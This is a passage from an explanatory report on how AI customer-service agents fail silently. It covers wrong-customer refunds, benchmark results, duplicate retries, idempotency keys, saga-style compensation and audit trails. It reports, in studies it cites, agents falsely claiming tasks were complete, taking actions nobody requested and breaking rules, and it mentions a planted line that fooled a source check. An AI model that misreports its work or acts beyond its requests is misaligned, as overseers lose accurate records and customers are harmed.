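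Suppose the agent picks the wrong record in 1% of cases and makes no other mistakes. Then 10 cases a day go wrong, each with five wrong calls, instead of the 49 that would go wrong if errors were independent. Either way, about 50 of the day's 5,000 calls are wrong. When errors depend on one another, fewer cases go wrong, but each one does more harm.

These errors are also harder to catch because all five calls use the same wrong number, so the records agree. A single wrong call tends to leave a mismatch, such as a complaint on one account and a refund on another. The 60% catch rate might be reasonable for a mixture of errors, but the usual token and schema checks would catch almost none of this kind unless the server also looked for the duplicate charge. If they catch none, 90 wrong cases build up in nine days, involving two customers each, or 180 people in total.

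Errors can also occur in many cases at once. A new version of the model or a badly worded tool description affects every similar chat from the moment the firm deploys it. A firm that has had one wrong refund a week for months could have 50 on the day after an update.

### Why no alarm goes off

The usual monitors for business software track failed requests, response times and uptime. They would show nothing wrong in the running example, because the systems are working. In Reddy and colleagues' airline test, too, most of gpt-4o-mini's failures left incorrect data in the database without any tool returning an error.

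Security monitors have a similar gap. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine points out that the agent's calls can be authenticated, its tokens valid and its web traffic ordinary, while the identity provider records only successful logins. Tools that centralize security logs may lack the context to tell whether an action was intended. The article offers no data, but its description closely fits the five calls.

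Each system also holds only some of the records. Billing has a settled charge and its refund, case management has a complaint and a resolution, and the identity system has a change of address. Even a monitor that joined all three by customer number would find a consistent history for 00059077. That history doesn't match the person in the chat, but a monitor would need independent evidence of who she was to detect the mismatch.

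Volume alarms don't catch the error either. If all 1,000 daily cases end in a £120 refund, the firm expects to pay out £120,000 a day. A refund to the namesake replaces a refund to the customer, so the count and the total stay the same. Even ten extra refunds would be hard to spot, because a daily count that averages 1,000 will vary by about 32 through chance alone if complaints arrive independently.

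Some measures of service even improve when an agent guesses. Its chats are shorter than those of an agent that asks for a date of birth, and the case still gets closed. A manager who compares two versions of an agent by handling time and resolution rate could easily choose the one that guesses more.

Surveys of companies can't fill this gap, because respondents can only report failures they know about. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, and two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers among them said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. A sponsored reprint of IBM's announcement in GovTech gives an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the past year. The survey counts only unintended or harmful events that required human correction, which leaves out mistakes nobody noticed. At 99% accuracy per call, the invented firm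 would have almost as many wrong cases in a single day as the average organisation reported in a year. The survey doesn't show whether the companies give their agents much less to do, get far better accuracy, or miss many errors.

ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports on a second survey, a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders commissioned by Sinch, a communications company. 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-communications agent because of governance failures. Among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature, the figure was 81%. Sinch's explanation is that these companies notice failures sooner. If that is right, some of the other companies are running agents that they would withdraw with better monitoring. But companies with mature guardrails may also have more agents to withdraw or stricter standards, and Sinch sells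 communications services to the companies it is advising.

### Tests that check the final records

Researchers can find silent failures in a simulation because they know what the records should contain at the end. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched the best-known test of this kind, τ-bench, in June 2024. Reddy and colleagues used the second version of τ-bench for their airline test. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes a task only if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain all the information the customer needed. An agent that refunded the namesake would fail, however many success responses it received.

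One successful run doesn't show that an agent is reliable enough for a support desk. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that a company needs to know how consistently its agent succeeds because it runs the agent thousands of times. The τ-bench family measures this with pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k separate attempts. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass^4 requires four successes out of four.

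The family's banking test is harder than the earlier ones and closer to a real company's procedures. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks for an agent at an invented financial firm, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a payment. The rules are scattered over 698 documents, where the agent also has to find some of its tools. A task needs 9.5 tool calls on average and 33 at most.

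Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the latest best scores for the banking tasks in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. It also runs two other benchmarks that cover business software. The *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* uses tasks by the software company ServiceNow from eight areas of business, and also grades the final state of the databases. *AutomationBench-AA* uses tasks by Zapier, which connects business applications, and scores the share of each task's objectives that the agent completes without breaking a rule.

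| Test | Measure | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Tasks completed in a single run | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Tasks completed | 51.1% | Claude Fable 5 |
| AutomationBench | Objectives completed | 94% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| AutomationBench | Objectives completed without breaking a rule | 79.3% | Gemini 4 Neon |

On AutomationBench, Gemini 4 Neon completed about 94% of the objectives, but almost 15 percentage points of that work came with a violation. A manager who checked only whether the work was done would have counted it as a success. Some small models had no violations, probably because they did too little to break a rule.

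Scores have risen quickly. When the banking test came out in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks in a single run. Artificial Analysis may have run the test differently from Shi and colleagues, so the increase is approximate, but it is too large to dismiss. On the older airline, retail and telephone tasks, leading models routinely score above 80%, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

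### What repeated runs add

The newest repeated-run figure for banking tasks comes from Sierra, which reports that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks in a single run and 20.6% in all four runs. GPT-5.2, the leader in March, completed 9.3% in all four runs. Artificial Analysis doesn't give a repeated-run figure for its banking leaders.

If every task were equally hard and every run independent, a model with a 37.4% success rate would complete only about 2% of the tasks four times in a row. GPT-5.5 completed ten times as many, so it must get some tasks right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. This helps a firm that can identify the safe tasks and give the agent only those. But it also makes comparing two runs of the same agent a weak check. The comparison will catch an occasional slip, but not a misunderstanding that both runs share.

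The failures resemble the running case. Shi and colleagues used language models to explain and group the unsuccessful runs. About 23% involved inefficient searches or unwarranted assumptions. In one task, for example, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and many agents assume without asking that she means credit cards. In about 4%, the agent believed the customer over the records. In one such task, the customer says the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money, and many agents pay her even though the system has just shown that a dispute is still under review.

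About another 5% of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. For example, a customer wants to dispute a payment and raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending. Many agents handle the requests in the order she made them, so the limit increase is rejected. These percentages are rough because the explanations came from a model, but they suggest that bad assumptions cause more failures than misplaced trust in the customer.

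When Shi and colleagues gave the agents every document they needed, the best agent still completed only 39.7% of the tasks. So a firm can't expect a better search tool alone to fix an agent that misapplies its rules.

CAR-bench tests ambiguity more directly, though with an in-car assistant instead of a support agent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the basic tasks, but on only 46% of those that required it to resolve an ambiguous request. GPT-5.2 fell from 61% to 42%. Neither model is among the newest, and choosing between two customers is different from working out what a driver meant. Still, the drop suggests that an average success rate can hide poor performance on the kind of lookup that started the running case.

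### Reworded requests and faulty results

A tool can also return a response that looks fine but is incomplete or out of date. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents under such conditions in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It reworded the requests, added irrelevant details, and made some tools fail or return altered data.

Rewording alone lowered the success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%. In the fault tests, the agents did best when the only fault was a timeout and worst when it was a request limit.

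| Fault | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% |
| Incomplete responses only | 97.5% |
| Mixture of faults | 96.25% |
| Request limits only | 93.75% |

These results are weak evidence that incomplete responses do little damage. Each row covers 80 runs, and the best and worst rows are only four successes apart. The tasks were also simple, such as booking a meeting or closing a support ticket, and an agent could often complete them without the missing data.

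The recovery figures are also inconclusive. The simpler of Gupta's two agent designs recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered, about 81%. But he counted only explicit errors, such as timeouts, as faults. The figure therefore excludes cases where an agent accepted incomplete data without flagging it, which are the cases most like the wrong lookup.

Gupta also claims that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but his own results show smaller gaps. In the two domains with the largest gap, the success rate fell from 87.5% for one run to 75% for two. The study covers 20 tasks and two models that are now old, so it is more useful as a method than as a forecast. A firm could test its own agent the same way by having a test system return a stale balance or a single wrong customer, then counting how often the agent detects the error.

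### How far the test results carry over

ServiceNow, whose tasks Artificial Analysis uses, describes its benchmark results as a floor because the benchmark tests models without the guardrails and workflows a company would add. ServiceNow sells such guardrails, but its argument is sound. A firm that used the single "settle double charge" operation described earlier would prevent many of the errors a model makes without guardrails.

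The tests also have faults that could raise or lower scores. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Japanese, reports that the original still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one right outcome, and that the original's method of combining scores overestimates some models. *Lost in Simulation* argues that the language models that play the customers are unreliable stand-ins for people. In the banking test, two reviewers with customer-service experience checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer's mistakes could have prevented success. This suggests that the simulated customers rarely make the test unfair, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't write in the ambiguous and ungrammatical way real customers do.

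A model's average score can also mislead a firm whose chain crosses several systems. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-5.5 first of 28 models at customer service but 20th on tasks in Teams, Microsoft's messaging software. If one agent has to work in both, its weaker area will limit the whole chain.

### Cases from business

Published business cases are much weaker evidence than the benchmarks. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a customer-service agent that had recently begun approving refunds against company policy. Amla works for Kyndryl, which advises companies on such problems, and one anecdote shows little about how often they happen.

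Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) tell a more detailed story in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*. They work for the consulting firm PwC and name no company, so the story is best treated as an illustration. A technology company uses four agents in four business systems. When one agent closes a sale, the others record the revenue, buy services from outside suppliers and raise the salesperson's commission.

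Each agent has permission for what it does, and every access review passes. But the system records the revenue and pays the commission before the full cost of the outside services is visible. In 87 cases the commission is larger than the profit on the sale. No alert fires for nine months, until somebody happens to compare sales with costs by hand. Unlike in the wrong lookup, no single call is wrong. The loss comes from the combination of calls, and an identity check would not have prevented it.

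The Meta account-recovery case remains the best real example of delayed detection. For about six weeks, the support tool sent password reset links to attackers, and each reset was a normal operation for that tool. Attackers caused this failure deliberately, so it is weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes without an attacker involved. But it shows that a large company can miss thousands of wrong but valid operations for weeks.

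### Human staff, fixed scripts and newer models

People and ordinary software fail silently too. A support worker who opens the namesake's record by mistake gets the same success responses as the agent, and the same monitors raise no alert. The benchmarks don't show whether agents do this more often than people. Shi and colleagues had reviewers confirm that each banking task was solvable, but didn't measure how often trained support staff would complete it.

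A fixed script can easily be wrong more often than an agent. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 daily searches return two customers. A script that always picks the first one will be wrong about half the time, or about 10 times a day. An agent that asks for a date of birth 99 times out of 100 and otherwise guesses will be wrong about once every ten days.

A single test will expose the script's mistake, but a tester who gives the agent 50 such cases still has about a 60% chance of never seeing it guess. The firm may therefore have more trouble finding the agent's errors, even if the agent makes far fewer of them than the script.

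Newer models also seem better at noticing that something has changed. Sierra reviewed thousands of runs and reports that the strongest agents search again whenever the conversation brings up something new, while the weakest search once and rely on what they found. The strongest agents are also more likely to stop when the work is done, while others take actions nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card. This is Sierra's interpretation of the runs, not a separate measurement, but it fits the rise in GPT-5.5's repeated-run score.

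In the running case, an agent with this habit might ask the customer for her old address before changing it and see that her answer doesn't match the record. That would stop the namesake's post from being redirected. But the address change is the fourth call, so by then the agent would already have opened a case in the wrong name and sent £120 to the wrong card.

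## Retries, unfinished work and undoing what an agent did

Suppose the agent has found the right customer, 00048213, who did pay £120 twice. It asks billing for a refund of £120. Billing sends the money, but the network loses the reply, and the harness reports a timeout to the model. The agent can't tell whether the refund went through, so the customer may receive £240 if it tries again, or nothing if it gives up.

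A timeout is consistent with three different histories.

| What happened to the first request | What a second request does |
|---|---|
| Billing never received it | Pays the £120 she is owed |
| Billing paid, but the reply got lost | Pays another £120 |
| It is still waiting in a queue | Pays £120, and the first request later pays another £120 |

Billing allows the second refund because the request specifies only a customer and an amount, and the customer still has one settled charge of £120 after the first refund. If the request also specified the charge, repeating it exactly would have no further effect. But the agent could still refund her twice by specifying the other charge on its second attempt.

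### Looking before trying again

An agent can check the account before it repeats a request. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with nine recent models. The agents used simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work, and Li made some calls fail in controlled ways. This table gives the results for the six strongest models.

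| Fault | Runs with a duplicated action |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but returned an error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strongest models nearly always checked before they retried, which prevents a duplicate refund when only the reply is missing. Checking fails when the request is delayed, because the agent sees no refund and sends another request, and then the first one arrives. GPT-6 Astra did best on this fault, with duplicates in 25% of runs, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check.

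Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Li proves this by comparing a request that is lost for good with one that is merely late. The account looks the same in both cases until the late request takes effect. An agent that always finishes the job in the first case must eventually resend the request, and in the second case the original may arrive after that, creating a duplicate. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

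Agents duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to check, compared with 28% of those they could look up in an accurate record. The rate was lower without a record because agents then usually asked a human operator instead of trusting what they saw. The simulated operator always knew the truth, so real staff would probably help less. Many software libraries automatically resend a failed request, with no signal to the program that made it. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

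In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so most of these failures were silent. Li caused the faults deliberately, so the rates don't show how often real services lose replies. Counting duplicates can also make an agent look safer than it is if it retries carelessly and gets lucky. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore scores whether the agent had good reason to retry separately from whether the retry did any harm.

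### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. For the refund, it works like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the caller creates a key and sends it with the request.
2. Billing writes the key into a table that accepts each key only once.
3. Billing records the refund in the same database transaction, so it saves both the key and the refund or neither.
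4. The reply gets lost, and the caller sends the same request with the same key.
5. Billing finds the key and returns the original result without paying again.

The single transaction in the third step also handles two copies of a request that arrive together. In the *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) design, the second copy waits for the first. If the first succeeds, the second gets the same receipt, and if the first fails, its entry disappears and the second may run. Even after a failure, the identifier stays bound to the original request, so nobody can reuse it for a different one. Billing also needs to send its own key to the payment processor, or the same uncertainty will recur at that step.

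A key prevents a late request from causing a duplicate payment, because the original and the retry carry the same key and billing pays only for the one that arrives first. When Li added key support to every action that needed it, agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

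### How an agent defeats the key

A developer may have the harness compute the key from the text of the request, so that identical requests get identical keys. That works for a conventional program, which resends the same text. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, and if a refund request includes a free-text reason, the agent may word it differently on a retry, which produces a different key.

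| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 00048213 | 00048213 |
| Amount in pence | 12000 | 12000 |
| Reason | Duplicate charge | Customer was charged twice |
| Computed key | 5f2a | c913 |
| Result | Billing pays £120, but the reply gets lost | Billing pays another £120 |

Billing treats the two different keys as two refunds, so the customer receives £240. A key may also fail to prevent overpayment if the agent changes its plan after a timeout, for example by sending two refunds of £60 or crediting £120 to her next bill through a different operation.

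The firm can fix this by having trusted code create the key from the case number and the charge, neither of which depends on the model's wording. Li suggests a harness that assigns one key to each intended action and replaces any key the model supplies on a retry. ScopeGate, the policy gate described earlier, also requires the key to come from trusted software. The firm's trusted code must also choose which of the two charges to refund, because an agent that named the other charge would get a new key.

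The code should also store the first request and resend it unchanged. The billing service in Li's test follows the rules of the payments company Stripe, so it rejects a known key if the rest of the request has changed. If the agent reworded the reason for a refund, billing could reject the request, and the agent might then conclude that the refund had failed and look for another way to pay. The key can't prevent every duplicate refund. A customer who uses the chat and then phones may have two cases about one charge, so billing still has to refuse a second full refund of any charge.

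If the harness crashes during a call, it needs a record of what it was attempting. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records each intended action before sending it. After a crash, any action without a confirmed result remains marked as unknown. The system may request a receipt from services that support them, but it never simply repeats the call.

### Why the three systems can't commit together

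Keys protect one call at a time, but the firm also needs the calls for a case to succeed or fail together. Within one database, a transaction guarantees this by discarding all the changes if any of them fails. The refund, the address and the case are in three databases, possibly run by different vendors, and none of them can discard a change that another has already saved.

Two-phase commit is the classic way to extend a transaction across several databases. A coordinator tells each database to prepare its change, and each one locks the affected records and guarantees that it can commit. Once all of them have done so, the coordinator tells them to commit. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that ordinary web APIs and mail servers don't offer the "prepare" step, and conclude that software sitting above such services can't make them commit as one. Two-phase commit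 also suits agents poorly because the records could stay locked while the model generates a response or the customer types.

Without it, changing the order of the calls doesn't help. Whether the firm issues the refund or changes the address first, the second call may fail and leave only the first change in place.

### Sagas and compensation

In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a weaker guarantee called a saga. The program splits a long task into steps, each an ordinary transaction in one database. Every step has a compensation, a second operation that offsets it. If the fourth step fails, the program runs the compensations for the third, second and first, in that order.

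A compensation, such as a refund, adds a new action to the record and leaves the original in place. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was without the money for a time.

In the original story, the agent made its four writes to the records of another person with the same name as the customer. Once the firm discovers this, it could use these compensations, working backwards from the last call.

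| Original write | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Close the case | Reopen it | The customer believes the firm has dealt with her complaint |
| 4. Change the address | Restore the old address | Post that the firm has already sent to the wrong home |
| 3. Refund £120 | Charge the namesake £120 | A charge she didn't expect, or one that her bank declines |
| 2. Open a case | Mark it as opened in error | A complaint in her history |

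To restore the old address, the firm must know what it was. The identity system returned only a success message, so the harness would have had to read and store the old address before replacing it. Even after the compensations, the firm still has to carry out the original customer's requests.

Some effects have no compensation. The customer has already read a message saying that everything is settled, and a correction can't change that. The namesake may have withdrawn the £120 in cash, in which case a new charge could push her account into overdraft. If she has looked at her account online, she has seen a stranger's new home address, and removing it from the screen doesn't reverse the disclosure.

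### Three designs for agents

In a conventional saga, a developer writes down every step and its compensation in advance. An agent chooses its steps at run time, so the system must have another way to work out what to undo. Three recent designs do this differently.

| | SagaLLM | Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) | Atomix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who matches an action with its compensation | A model, while planning | A developer or the tool's maker; otherwise a model | A developer, for each tool |
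| Who decides to undo | Code that a model wrote, or a replanning step | Ordinary code, after retries and alternatives fail | Ordinary code, when the task aborts |
| What it records | A stack of compensations | Each tool call, with its inputs, result and errors | What each call read and changed, its idempotency key and whether code can reverse it |
| What it does with irreversible actions | Not described in the comparison below | Treats an action with no known compensation as harmless | Holds them back until the task commits |

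Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival system, describe SagaLLM in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. By their account, SagaLLM has a model write a full plan, asks a person to approve it and then has a model turn it into code. If a step fails, the code runs the compensations in reverse order. If the plan no longer fits, SagaLLM makes a new one.

RAC works without a plan and records each tool call in a log as the agent works. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, ordinary code works backwards through the log and compensates for each call. RAC then tells the agent what it has undone, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct events.

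RAC gets its compensations from the developer's settings or from the tool's description, where a booking tool can name the matching cancellation tool. It uses a language model only when neither source names a compensation. In most of the reported tests, though, Perera and colleagues let the model find the compensations, so undoing actions depended on a language model more than the phrase "deterministic implementation" suggests.

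They compared the systems on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, with failures added. SagaLLM and RAC both succeeded on 97% of airline tasks and nearly all retail tasks. On telephone-support tasks, SagaLLM succeeded on 100% and RAC on 99%, but handing the customer to a person counted as success. RAC completed 99% of those tasks itself, while SagaLLM completed 2%.

The systems differed more on three new tasks whose instructions did not mention the possible failures. Each system attempted each task three times.

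| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs when machines fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Schedule jobs when machines fail for good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book three flights when the third always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight task is closest to the running case because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. SagaLLM's main weakness was repeated replanning. In one extra test without limits, it made ten new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up.

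Three runs per task are very few, and the comparison favours RAC because its developers designed the new tasks and repaired SagaLLM's code themselves. They couldn't get the published code to run, and SagaLLM's creators didn't reply to them. Their paper also gives two different results for RAC on one of the older tasks, three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another. RAC failed the flight task all three times when they replaced the small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the stronger GPT-5.4.

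Two of RAC's rules would also cause problems in the running example. RAC undoes the whole task, so if the address change failed, it would take back a refund that the customer was owed. It treats a tool without a compensation as having no side effects, because otherwise a rollback would stop at harmless operations such as printing a line of text. An email has no "unsend" tool, so RAC could finish a rollback without accounting for the email.

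### Holding back what nobody can undo

Atomix deals with that last problem by sorting actions before they happen. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the three bookings immediately because it can cancel them, even if the hotel charges a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent it is queued. If the flight fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. It also waits until no earlier task can still change the same records, so two agents working on one booking don't overwrite each other's changes.

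The researchers tested Atomix against simpler methods they had built themselves. In one test, an agent prepared emails that it should not send, because another part of the task had failed or become out of date.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring an earlier checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 0 |
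| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

The saga did badly because it acts first and compensates later, which doesn't work for an email that can't be recalled. Every method sent all 500 emails it should have sent. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on its labels. If a developer labels a tool wrongly, that tool loses most of its protection, and no error message will reveal the mistake.

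In a second test, agents using GPT-4.1 handled 30 retail tasks while 30% of calls failed in some way. Atomix left a clean result in 17 tasks and the checkpoint method in 16, which is no real difference. The other methods each left a clean result in at most two. The researchers chose that fault rate to stress the methods, so the gap between the top two and the rest would probably be smaller in normal use.

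If the firm used Atomix for refunds, it would also have to change the rule that a case may close only once billing has returned a refund number, because a held refund doesn't have one yet. The firm would have to hold the closure and the final message too, and release them after the refund. Atomix releases held actions one at a time, so it can send the refund and then fail to send the message. It records which actions went out and reports the rest to staff.

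None of these designs would have protected the namesake by default, because they react to failures and every call on her account succeeded. Atomix lets a firm add its own check just before the task commits, and RAC lets a developer describe errors for a model to look for. With either, the firm still has to supply the evidence that the account is wrong.

### Recovering when the outcome stays unclear

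RAC and Atomix mostly concern what to do once a program knows that something has failed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) covers what an agent should do while it doesn't know whether something has failed. The paper's program can look up a record, wait, write, compensate or hand the case to a person. It keeps a list of every situation consistent with what it has observed and blocks any action that would add a violation in even one of them. It declares the task complete only if that is true in all of them.

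After the refund times out, for example, such a program could still change the address, which doesn't depend on the refund. It could then query billing and repeat the refund only while the original key was still valid. Services may delete old keys, and retrying with an expired key is no safer than retrying without one.

Zhu and colleagues first compared a planner, which looks several steps ahead, with three simpler sets of rules. All four safely completed 28 of 37 test cases. The planner's simulated fees were about 2% lower than those of one set of rules, but it took 9.5 seconds of total computing time instead of 0.14. Simple rules therefore seem good enough for these cases.

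They then gave the task to two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, and kept the program that blocks unsafe actions in place throughout.

| | Models given the evidence only | Models also given the planner's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases safely completed, out of 58 | 9 | 30 |
| Unsafe actions proposed and blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

So a model that could see the relevant evidence often still failed to use it correctly. The study didn't test whether advice from the simple rules would have helped as much, though that seems likely given the first result. The test conditions were also generous, since only the true case was hidden from the program. It had a list of the possible delays and of how every later attempt could turn out, and no ordinary billing vendor publishes anything like that.

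Even then, some cases remained unresolved. In one, the intended change had taken place, but no available record could prove it. In another, a delayed action took effect after the permission for it had expired, because the service checked permission only when the request arrived. A queued refund could likewise go through after the firm had withdrawn the agent's authority.

### Systems that could undo a whole task

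These designs all work around services built for other callers. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, a paper for next year's volume of a database journal, propose changing the services themselves. They want each service to do five things:

- accept an identifier for the task, pass it on to any other service it calls, and reverse all of that task's effects on request;
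- treat a change as tentative until the caller confirms it, or else offer a compensation;
- make a change only if the data the agent read is still current;
- state whether each operation is read-only, repeatable or reversible, and name the operation that reverses it;
- give each agent a cheap private copy of the data, and merge it later in a way that reveals conflicts.

In the running example, the harness would send one task identifier with all five calls. If the firm discovered the mistake, it could ask each system to reverse everything under that identifier, without first working out which calls the agent had made. With private copies, the agent could prepare the refund and the address change where nobody else would see them, and a program could check the customer's identity before merging them. A private copy can't contain a real payment, though, so the refund couldn't be paid until the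 merge.

Mraz and colleagues present this as a vision, and their experiments cover a different part of the problem, in which several agents edit the same software at once. On one task, running agents in parallel cut the time by about 40% but introduced errors. A parallel plan that also tracked what each agent read and wrote gave correct results and was still 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence. That supports keeping such records but doesn't show that three business systems could reverse a task together. They also leave open how different systems would agree on what counts as the same moment to return to.

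### Reserving first and committing last

A firm can get part of this benefit now through a pattern called try-confirm-cancel, if its services can reserve a change before making it. The agent's software first asks every service to reserve its part of the task. If every reservation succeeds, the software confirms them all, and if any fails, it cancels the rest. In the email test above, this method did as well as Atomix, but the email tool needed about 50 lines of code, compared with 17 for Atomix.

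| Operation | Reserve | Commit | Can a typical API do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a card | Hold the amount | Collect it | Often; hotels do it for deposits |
| Book travel | Place a hold | Confirm the booking | Depends on the provider |
| Refund a charge | Mark it "refund pending" | Send the money | Usually the firm must build this |
| Change an address | Store it as pending | Replace the old one | Usually the firm must build this |
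| Send an email | Save a draft | Send it | Yes, but nobody can cancel it afterwards |

The freeCodeCamp guide's advice to create an intent and confirm it later would let the firm reserve a refund before issuing it. If the firm did the same for address changes, the agent could reserve both the refund and the new address, and code could compare them with the customer's login before confirming either. A mistaken reservation would do little harm, because no money would have moved and no post would have gone to the wrong address.

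A reservation needs a time limit because it ties up money or blocks other changes. If the refund goes through and the address reservation then expires, the task is again left half done. A longer limit makes that less likely but leaves records blocked for longer when an agent abandons a chat. Where a service offers no reservations, the firm can at least do the reversible work first, send the refund next and message the customer last.

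### When undoing goes wrong

There is still little research on undoing an agent's work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and calls rollback "the rarest capability", though it doesn't claim to cover the whole field. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes rollback among six ways to interrupt an agent, but Tallam has so far built only the core of the program that decides on such interruptions.

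A compensation is another call, so it can fail too. Suppose the firm charges the namesake £120 to recover the mistaken refund and the call times out. If the harness retries without an idempotency key, it may take £240 from someone who never contacted the firm. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat a timed-out compensation as a new unknown outcome and don't assume it reversed anything.

A compensation also needs its own authorization. The agent in the example may refund a card but not charge one, and its token for customer 00048213 gives it no authority over customer 00059077. Giving all refund agents the right to charge cards would let them correct their mistakes, but a mistaken or hijacked agent could then take money as well as give it away. Restoring a previous address carries a similar risk, because a thief could request it just after the real customer had moved. Having staff approve compensations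 that take money or change contact details is safer, though it slows the correction.

Other people and programs may also have acted on the mistaken record. Suppose the namesake moves house a week after the agent's error and enters her new address on the website. If the firm now restores the address from before the error, it will overwrite a correct one. Mraz and colleagues hold that undoing one agent's work must leave other agents' work intact, unless the other work relied on the data being undone. The version check described earlier can protect later changes to a single record, because it allows the old address to be restored only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. It can't bring back a replacement card that another program has already posted to the wrong house.

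## Monitoring, human approval and stopping a chain

A firm can undo an agent's mistake only after somebody has noticed it and found every call that followed from it. The five calls in the running example left records in three systems, and nothing in those records links them to the woman who wrote in. The firm has to store that link while the agent works, because staff may not be able to recover it later.

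### What to record

A trace identifier is an identifier shared by every call for the same task. The harness creates it when the chat opens and sends it with each request, and each system stores it with its own record. If a vendor's API has no field for it, the harness can keep a list matching the trace identifier to the case or refund number in each response.

The identifier only groups the calls. To explain them, the firm also needs to record who asked, what the agent sent, what it relied on, why the policy gate allowed the call and what changed. The table shows such a record for the third call, in the version of the story where the customer didn't log in. It assumes that the customer entered an email address in the chat form and that ordinary code stored it before the agent started.

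| Field | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | T-5512, the same for all five calls |
| Time and position | 10:04:12, third call |
| User | Not logged in; entered email address A |
| Agent | Support agent, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Values sent | Account 00059077, 12000 pence |
| Data relied on | A name search that returned 00048213 and 00059077 |
| Policy decision | Allowed, under the rule for refunds up to £150 |
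| Resulting state | £120 returned to the card on account 00059077 |

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a similar record that also states who approved an action and how often the agent has used that approval. The harness writes the record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and the agent can't change the store that holds it. Each record includes a hash of the previous one (a short fingerprint computed from that record's contents), so if someone later edits or deletes a record, the hashes no longer match. The design doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole store.

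The data an agent relied on is the hardest field to fill in correctly, because text can contain a false claim about its own source. In a study by Kekatos and colleagues that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness should therefore label each piece of text on arrival with the tool call that produced it.

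Harnesses also summarise long conversations to save space. In another test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the conditions users had set. A summary might omit the customer's request not to use her old card, so the record needs a pointer to the full chat.

The records take up little storage. They averaged 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test, so 5,000 calls a day would take up about 2.6 megabytes, not counting the chats. But the records contain customers' data, so the firm has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

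### Comparing records across systems

Reconciliation means comparing records from different systems to find contradictions. With the trace identifier in place, a short program can check whether each refund went to the person who asked for it:

1. It takes a refund from billing and uses the trace identifier to find the chat.
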